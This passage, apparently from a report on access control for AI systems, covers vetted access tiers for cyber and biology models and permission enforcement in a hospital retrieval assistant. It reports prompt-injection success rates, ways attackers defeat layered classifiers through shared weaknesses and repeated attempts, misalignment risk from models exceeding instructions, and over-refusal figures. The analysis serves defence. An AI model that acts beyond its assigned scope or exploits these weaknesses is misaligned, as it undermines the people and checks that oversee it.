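Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, depends more on the applicant's institution and purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions, and sponsored access for developers of defensive tools. Early participants included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. Companies can also get access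 for approved research after a governance review.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General models with fewer safeguards, plus security models | GPT-Rosalind |
| Levels | Blue and Red, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | No comparable public tiers |
| Main test | Identity, account security and authorized security work | A qualified team and an approved purpose |
| Individuals | Blue only, with rare exceptions | Routes mainly for organisations |

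OpenAI's announcement describes qualified teams in general terms and doesn't tie access to any particular certificate, although laboratories already hold biosafety certificates of the kind Wybitul had in mind. Using these certificates might make access easier to control in biology than in other fields. Applicants may come from any country. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists trusted access first among the five parts of the company's plan, so the company may develop clearer access levels later.

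### Verified and estimated attributes

A company can confirm a user's attributes with a photo ID or a business register, or estimate them from behaviour. For example, it might estimate whether a chatbot user is under 18 from their writing style, topics and times of use, so that it can restrict some content without asking everyone for a passport.

Suppose 10,000 of a company's 100,000 users are under 18, and an age estimator recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. The company restricts 9,000 minors and misses 1,000. It also restricts 4,500 adults, a third of everyone restricted. If those adults can show an ID to remove the restriction, most of the harm to them is a short delay, and the company collects documents from far fewer people than if it checked everyone.

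Estimation is much less suitable for deciding who may develop exploits. Attackers have a strong reason to imitate professionals, and can easily do so by asking expert questions in expert language. An estimate could reasonably trigger verification or review, but it shouldn't grant access by itself.

Verified attributes have limits too. A certificate in offensive security proves that its holder can break into systems, but the holder may not have permission to do so. Like the hospital's roster, verification also goes out of date, for example when a tester leaves the approved firm.

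### Who may defend themselves?

These programmes give private companies considerable power over who can use the best defensive tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June. They included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

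Access to Mythos can be a large advantage, so organisations outside the Glasswing programme had reason to feel exposed. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The figure comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many they would have found without Mythos.

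Anthropic has partly answered this objection by publishing its criteria, opening the lowest tier to individuals and giving qualified applicants that tier while they wait for a higher one. Universal access would help attackers as well as defenders, and a total ban would leave defenders with weaker tools. Still, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the same company reviews the new application. An independent appeal would help, especially for foreign operators of critical systems, whose applications for the top tier involve the US government.

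Verification can also exclude researchers who lack recognised credentials. Wybitul acknowledged that this would happen to legitimate scientists in countries where the required certificates are unavailable, and suggested manual approval until local authorities could offer an alternative. Anthropic's lighter requirements for small testing firms serve a similar purpose. But newcomers without an employer can't apply for the offensive tiers at either company, whatever they have achieved. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the system to the rules that make banks identify their customers, and observes that offensive research can no longer come from an anonymous account. That seems a real loss for researchers who avoid using their names because they fear legal threats, but it is hard to avoid because a company can't verify people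 without knowing who they are.

### Retention and surveillance

*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes specialists accepting closer surveillance of their activities in exchange for access to Claude without its filters. By default, everyone in Anthropic's programme must let the company retain data so that it can look for misuse. This is a serious request for a security team, because its prompts may describe unrepaired flaws that anyone who stole the stored conversations would learn about.

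Customers who already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with no data retained. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as flagging misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. If it works, it would detect such misuse without giving Anthropic a permanent copy of everything, though the customer would still have to accept automated monitoring. OpenAI handles retention separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include a retention exemption.

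### Shared and stolen accounts

Companies verify a person or an organisation, but requests come from an account, so anyone who steals a verified account gets its owner's level of access. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore require stronger logins from verified users than from ordinary customers. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have physical security keys, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. For GPT-6 Cyber on the API, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Under Anthropic's current Defense rules, a stolen API key could work for up to seven days, which is probably why the company is abolishing such keys.

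These controls don't stop an approved tester from entering questions for an unapproved friend. Limiting the number of testers helps a little, because an administrator can review a list of 25 people more carefully than one of 2,500. Monitoring may also reveal unusual requests.

A business could share its access much more widely by connecting its approved account to a public chatbot. The chatbot would become a confused deputy, using the firm's authority for anyone who typed a question. OpenAI forbids customer-facing use of Daybreak and directs businesses that want it to a separate partner programme. Anthropic allows approved firms to do security work for clients if their own staff operate the model and review what the client receives. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet approve products that let customers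 write their own prompts.

### Wrongful blocks and misuse

There is good evidence that legitimate users still meet refusals, but there are few figures on how often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had experienced high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model already restricted to approved users. That model's score of 57.3% in the table above is consistent with this, though the test focused on especially sensitive requests.

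In August OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and apologised for the disruption. Affected users could reapply under the current rules but were not guaranteed to regain access. People who failed verification in the ordinary way could not retry or appeal at that time, and support staff couldn't tell them why they had failed. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should not have qualified.

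Misuse by approved users is harder to assess because the companies' programme pages give no count of users removed for misuse and no estimate of how much goes unnoticed. Without these figures, readers can't conclude that verification works well or that it fails. A useful report would give the number of approved accounts, the number suspended, the reasons for suspension, and the number of blocked requests that turned out to be legitimate.

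Even an honest user can cause harm if the model goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, meaning behaviour that the user and developer don't intend. It recommends running these models in isolated environments, with a separate check on risky actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should help, but a tester at the hospital would still want the network to block connections to anybody else's servers.

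### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls work because customers send their requests to the company's servers, where software can check the login, run the classifiers and record what happens. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own computers without these controls. They can also train away its refusals, and the developer can't revoke copies already downloaded.

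The developer can instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

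The model therefore failed 19% of the tasks, about twice the 9.5% it would have failed with the material included, but it kept more than four fifths of its improvement over its predecessor. It probably kept so much because much of hacking is understanding and writing software, which Moonshot had every reason to teach the model. Somebody could also train the published model on the missing material. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with biology, knowledge that the developers had filtered out was harder to restore than knowledge they had tried to unlearn, but that model was tiny by comparison and had far less knowledge of related subjects.

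Filtering also weakens the model for everyone, so the hospital's security team gets the same model as a criminal, and verifying the team cannot restore the missing capabilities. Weights that work fully only with a secret key might one day let companies reserve those capabilities for verified users, but researchers have tested that idea only on small models.

Open models also limit what the access tiers can achieve. Keeping Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber from an attacker matters only for tasks that a downloadable model can't yet do as well. OpenAI says it is supplying defenders quickly because it expects advanced hacking abilities to spread, and it wants defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers have comparable tools.

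## What do the combined checks cost, and what do they still let through?

A hospital could apply most of these checks to a single question from the billing clerk. Each one takes time, needs maintenance and misses something, so the hospital has to choose which are worth adding.

### A delay budget for one question

The figures below come mostly from *Securing the Agent*, which timed an open-source system holding 300 documents from three simulated departments. The permission-lookup figure comes from *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019), which describes the service that checks who may open what in Google products such as Drive and YouTube. A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second.

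| Step | Time | Part due to access control |
|---|---|---|
| Check the clerk's token with an authentication server | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| Look up the clerk's permissions in a central service | about 3 ms | about 3 ms |
| Search the documents with a permission filter | 289 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Write the answer with a small model on local hardware | about 450 ms | none |
| Or write it with a commercial model over the internet | 3–7 seconds | none |

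The model can start after about 306 ms, of which access control takes about 23 ms. Those 23 ms are 3% of the total response time with the small local model and less than 1% with the commercial one. In the complete tests, filtered searches were slightly faster than unfiltered ones, because the commercial model's response time varied by far more than the time the filter added.

Times would probably be longer in a real hospital, because the authentication server was a simple stand-in and the local model had only about a billion parameters. But the application can save time by verifying the token's signature itself instead of calling the authentication server.

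The filter also costs more for users who may read very little. In these tests, each department owned a third of the documents. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the cost of searching an index that mixes permitted and forbidden vectors as:

cost = a × log N + b × λ × s + c

N is the number of vectors in the index, and s is the number of candidates a search normally keeps. The constants a, b and c depend on the hardware. λ is N divided by the number of vectors the user may read, so it is 3 for a user who may read a third of the index and 100 for a user who may read 1%. The middle term, which usually matters most, is about 33 times larger for the second user.

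Keeping a separate index for each role holds λ at 1, but it took 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage on the three datasets that Han and colleagues used. Their alternative groups documents by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. It answered queries 8.7 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee, the partitioning method described in the section on retrieval, though they ran this comparison themselves.

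A check that adds little delay can still make the results much less useful. In *Securing the Agent*, filtering after the search added only 3 ms with 50,000 chunks, but the share of correct results in the top five fell to 0.2%.

### The cost of keeping control on the server

The largest delay in that paper depended on where the software that coordinates searches and model calls ran. A filtered query took a median of 3.4 seconds when this software ran on the user's side and 6.4 seconds when it ran on the server. Running it on the server also roughly halved the number of queries the system handled at busy times.

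Neither arrangement leaked anything while the filter was on. But software on the clerk's computer protects the records only if it always calls the filtered search. Someone could modify it to call the unfiltered search, which returned other departments' data in nearly every test. The hospital should therefore keep control on the server and try to shorten the extra three seconds, which came from an additional round trip to run the search as a tool, not from the permission check.

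### Delay before the first word and delay per word

A clerk who can read the answer as it appears will tolerate a slow answer better than a blank screen. Let f be the delay before the model's first word, n the number of words, w the time to write each word and v the time a second model needs to verify the answer. The clerk's wait for the first word is:

- without a verifier: f
- with a verifier that reads the whole answer first: f + (n × w) + v

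If f is 0.5 seconds and the model writes 200 words at 25 ms each, the full response takes 5.5 seconds. A verifier that takes one second raises the total to only 6.5 seconds, but the clerk waits all of that time for the first word instead of 0.5 seconds.

These figures are invented, because few studies of verifiers report the delay they add. Lorenzo and colleagues did not measure it for ARBITER, which runs a model before and after each answer, but they warn that the accumulated delay may rule out real-time use. A verifier adds one more model call, which could take roughly half a second to several seconds. Checking a short database query before it runs should be much quicker than checking a long answer.

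An output classifier that scores each word mainly adds delay per word. If it runs alongside the model on separate hardware, the slower of the two determines how fast the answer appears. If the model takes 25 ms per word, a classifier that takes 5 ms would be barely noticeable, while one that takes 40 ms would stretch a 200-word answer from 5 seconds to 8.

Steering works inside the model and slows generation. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, it added 0.9 to 1.9 seconds to average response times, which were 7.5 to 9.1 seconds without it. Putting the policy in the prompt made one model 1.5% slower and the other two 15% and 35% faster, probably because those two wrote shorter answers or refused more often.

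### What can run at the same time

The token check has to finish first because every later check needs the clerk's identity. After that, the application can look up permissions while the embedding model converts the question into a vector. A classifier can inspect the question while the main model begins its answer, provided the application displays nothing and runs no tools until the classifier has finished.

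Running permission checks on individual search results in parallel also saves time. A single search often needs tens to hundreds of these checks, according to Pang and colleagues. One hundred checks run one after another at 3 ms each would take 300 ms, as long as the search itself. In parallel, they would take only as long as the slowest check.

At the busiest times, about 1% of Zanzibar's checks took longer than 20 ms. If delays were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 checks took longer than 20 ms would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Zanzibar reduces these delays by also sending a slow database request to a second server and using whichever reply arrives first.

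### What caching does to revoked permissions

Caching recent decisions avoids repeated lookups, but a cached permission can stay in effect after it has been revoked. Delays from several caches can add up. Suppose a copy of the staff directory refreshes every five minutes, the decision point keeps what it reads from that copy for one minute, and the application reuses each decision for ten seconds. If each cache refreshes just before the data it copies changes, a dismissed clerk keeps access for 6 minutes and 10 seconds.

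A cache that lasts minutes seems hard to justify when it shortens an answer that takes seconds by about 20 ms. One that lasts a few seconds can cover the many checks in one search. Zanzibar rounds the time of each check up to the next one or ten seconds, so checks made close together can share results. Even so, its main cache answered only about 10% of checks. Google's engineers valued it mostly because it kept popular groups from overloading the database.

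Pang and colleagues also describe a more specific danger, which they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose a hospital revokes a doctor's access to a patient's record, and a psychiatrist adds a note a few seconds later. If the system checks the new note against a saved copy of the old permissions, the doctor can read it even though the psychiatrist wrote it after the doctor lost access.

Zanzibar prevents this with a timestamp. When the psychiatrist saves the note, the application requests a token from Zanzibar that records the current time, and stores it with the note. Any later check on the note includes the token, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least that recent. The doctor can't read the new note, but for a few seconds Zanzibar might still check existing notes against older permissions, unless the application requests a fresher check.

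Fresh permissions take longer to fetch because the data may have to come from another region. 95% of checks finished within about 10 ms when the timestamp was more than ten seconds old, and within 60 ms when it was newer. A hospital with one data centre would avoid most of this difference.

Every added service can also fail, and an application that can't reach the decision point has to refuse everybody. Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows less than two minutes of downtime a quarter. If a hospital's assistant depends on five services, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all five would be working 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). The assistant would be unavailable for about 3.6 hours a month, so doctors would need another way to reach records in an emergency.

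### Which layers cover which information

In this table, "enforced" means that ordinary software applies a rule however the question is worded, assuming correct identities, labels and routing. "Reduced" means that a model makes disclosure less likely. Derived facts are conclusions drawn from sources the user is allowed to read, such as a diagnosis inferred from appointments and invoices.

| Layer | Stored documents | Database rows | Knowledge in weights | Derived facts | Tool results |
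|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission filter on retrieval | enforced | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Database row and column rules | not covered | enforced | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Intersection rule for recipients | enforced | enforced | not covered | not covered | enforced |
| Model or adapter only for cleared users | not covered | not covered | enforced | not covered | not covered |
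| Permission and source checks on tool calls | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | enforced |
| Policy in the prompt, role training or steering | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced |
| Output classifier or verifier | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced | reduced |

No layer enforces a rule on derived facts, so the hospital can only make their disclosure less likely.

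The entry for weights covers only what the hospital added through fine-tuning, not what the base model learned from public text. *Securing the Agent* likewise excludes the model's own knowledge from its guarantee.

The last two rows guarantee nothing, although they look like the best value because they cover everything. Some of their entries are guesses, since most studies tested only one or two kinds of information. For instance, nobody has measured how well steering protects tool results.

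### How the misses combine

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of forbidden requests. If they fail independently, all three miss the same request 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the same wordings defeat all three, the combined rate is still 10%, and the extra checks have achieved nothing. In general:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

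If each later check misses half of what got past the earlier ones, the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 25 times the rate if the checks failed independently. Even if only 1% of forbidden requests have a wording that defeats every check, the combined rate can't fall below 1%, which is ten times the independent rate.

Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER with a check on the question, a check on the answer, and both. The same model performed both checks. Their published recall gives these rates of missed forbidden requests:

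| Model | Question check only | Answer check only | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40% | 13% | 5% | 9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 23% | 32% | 7% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 56% | 8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 21% | 4% | 7% |

All four combinations did worse than they would if the two checks failed independently, but this is weak evidence that the checks share a weakness. Judging by the published scores, roughly 20% to 30% of forbidden requests failed even with both checks off, and these are counted as caught in every column. Correcting for this removes the gap for DeepSeek-R1 and shrinks the other gaps to between five and seven requests out of 261. The test questions were also ordinary, whereas an attacker would search for wordings that defeat both checks.

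Additional checks also refuse more legitimate requests. If three independent checks each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests, together they refuse about 14% (1 − 0.95³). With Llama 3.1, ARBITER's question check wrongly refused about 61 of 128 permitted requests, and using both of its checks raised that to about 81.

### Which layers fail together

A policy in the prompt, a verifier, a role-trained model and an output classifier all rely on a model interpreting language, so one misleading wording can affect several of them at once. The risk is probably highest when one model does two of these jobs, as in ARBITER. Using a different model as the verifier should help, but two models trained on similar text may misread the same sentence in the same way. They also tend to struggle with the same kinds of policy, such as long ones.

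A permission filter doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't interpret the question. In *Securing the Agent*, 90 prompt-injection probes retrieved another department's data 62% of the time in one unfiltered setup and 80% in the other. With the filter on, none succeeded in either setup. Zero successes in 90 probes could still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%, but rewording the question doesn't change the clerk's groups, which is another reason to expect zero.

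Ordinary rules also have shared weaknesses. The retrieval filter, the database and the tool check may all take the clerk's role from the same staff directory. If the directory wrongly lists the clerk as a doctor, all three will release the diagnosis, and so will an output check that looks up the same role. A model might flag something the rules miss, such as a user listed as a doctor who asks only about invoices.

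The hospital gains most by combining checks that fail for different reasons. A permission filter followed by an output classifier is a better pair than two classifiers in a row, because the classifier may still flag a mislabelled operation note as a diagnosis after the filter lets it through.

There is little evidence on how layered checks perform against people who adapt to them. The attacks described earlier, which succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's paired question and answer classifiers, were designed against a prototype, so attacks aimed at the later system could succeed more often. The company's newer design held up well against people attacking it directly, but only on detailed weapons questions.

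### Repeated attempts

Even a very low miss rate gives poor protection if somebody can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

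Three independent checks that together let through 0.1% of attempts will therefore probably fail at least once against a program that tries 1,000 times. As with ARBITER, real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

A rate limit slows repeated attempts. At 20 questions an hour, 1,000 attempts take 50 hours, which a program could finish over a long weekend. A limit of 20 a day would stretch that to 50 days, but few clerks could work with it. The hospital could instead limit how many refused questions a clerk can have, since an honest one should have few.

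Reviewing staff whose questions are often refused works only if the assistant rarely refuses legitimate requests. Suppose 2,000 staff each ask 100 permitted questions a day, and the hospital flags anyone with five or more refusals in a day for review. If the assistant wrongly refuses 0.5% of questions at random, the hospital flags an honest employee about once every three days. If it wrongly refuses 5%, the hospital flags more than 1,100 honest employees every day, which is too many to review, so over-refusal weakens security as well as annoying staff.

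Logging is more valuable than its accuracy on any one question suggests, because repetition also gives the hospital more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt triggers an alarm with probability q that stops the attacker at once. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p at 0.1% and q at only 1%, this is about 9%, compared with near certainty for an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely. The calculation assumes that someone responds to the alarm immediately. If reviewers read the log once a week, an automated attack may finish long before anyone sees the alarm. An attacker can also spread attempts over several stolen accounts, so the hospital should count refusals by patient record as well as by user.

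Few papers on defences address attacks that span many queries. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 135 papers on RAG in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 31 studied attacks on many future questions or on records explored through repeated queries. Only two of the 56 mainly about defences addressed such attacks, and only one of the 15 evaluation papers focused on them. Xu and colleagues point out that defending against these attacks requires looking at queries together, which a check on one question at a time can't do.

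If the clerk's first attempt reveals the diagnosis, logging doesn't undo the disclosure. Reviewing the log can only establish what happened and prevent it from happening again.

### Keeping roles and attributes correct

The staff time these checks require is likely to be a bigger burden on the hospital than the milliseconds of delay they add. If access depends on job, ward, shift and type of device, a hospital with 20 jobs, 15 wards, three shifts and two types of device could need as many as 20 × 15 × 3 × 2 = 1,800 roles. One more yes-or-no condition, such as whether the employee has completed privacy training, doubles this to 3,600. Many combinations would never occur, but an administrator would have to work out which.

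With ABAC, the extra condition is one more clause in a rule, but somebody has to keep the attributes correct. If 2,000 employees have five attributes each, the hospital maintains 10,000 values. If 1% of those values are wrong, independently of each other, about 5% of employees (1 − 0.99⁵), or roughly 98 people, have at least one wrong value. The hospital has to look for the ones with too much access, for example by asking each ward manager to confirm a staff list every month.

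Changing roles can also require changing the search index. For a million vectors, Han and colleagues' thorough method took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes to plan how to group the documents, depending on the storage limit. Their quicker method took two to four seconds and produced a search of similar speed. Frequent reorganisation therefore needn't be a problem, although the system must still build the new indexes after planning.

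### Deriving policies from access records

A hospital that wants to move from old access lists to ABAC has to write the rules first. Policy mining is an attempt to infer them from existing decisions. If the records show that cardiology doctors may open cardiology files and nobody else may, one rule can replace thousands of entries.

In More and Sural's largest tests, a program generated 20 random rules and applied them to every pair of user and resource. The rules permitted about 10% of the pairs. A language model then received the attributes and decisions and had to propose rules. The program applied the proposed rules to the same pairs and compared the results with the original decisions.

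The table gives results for the two Gemini 2.5 models when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were correct, and recall is the share of rightful permissions that the proposed rules granted:

| Decisions | Pro: precision / recall | Pro: rules | Flash: precision / recall | Flash: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% / 100% | 4 | 100% / 100% | 6 |
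| 2,000 | 54% / 100% | 10 | 100% / 96% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 36% / 100% | 10 | 94% / 68% | 26 |
| 4,000 | 23% / 85% | 34 | 99% / 82% | 112 |
| 5,000 | 85% / 56% | 6 | 61% / 15% | 10 |

Both models made no errors at 1,000 decisions and used fewer rules than the program had. Their results became erratic with more decisions. At 4,000, Pro's rules permitted roughly a third of what they should have refused. Flash made hardly any such errors at that size, but it needed 112 rules and still missed 18% of the permissions it should have granted.

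Some of these failures don't show up in accuracy alone. At 5,000 decisions, Flash's rules were 89% accurate, but a policy that refused everyone would have scored about 90%. More and Sural estimate that losing one percentage point of accuracy on 10,000 decisions means writing about 100 additional rules for exceptions.

Newer models would probably do better, but the test was tiny. Its 5,000 decisions correspond to 50 employees and 100 records, while a hospital has thousands of employees and millions of records. The published figures may also overstate the models' performance, because More and Sural's procedure allowed a second attempt when the first result looked poor and kept the better of the two.

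The hospital can at least test mined rules before using them, by running an ordinary program that applies them to every past decision and lists the disagreements. For Pro's 34 rules with 4,000 decisions, the list would have about 1,300 entries, so the hospital would notice the problem before putting the policy into use.

The test can't detect errors in the records. If the old system let all staff open the doctors' pay spreadsheet, a perfectly mined policy would permit it too. Somebody who knows the hospital still has to read the rules and ask whether each one should exist. More and Sural suggest letting a conventional algorithm derive a correct but long set of rules, then using a language model to merge and simplify them. A program could then confirm that the shorter version makes the same decisions, leaving the reviewer with fewer rules to read.
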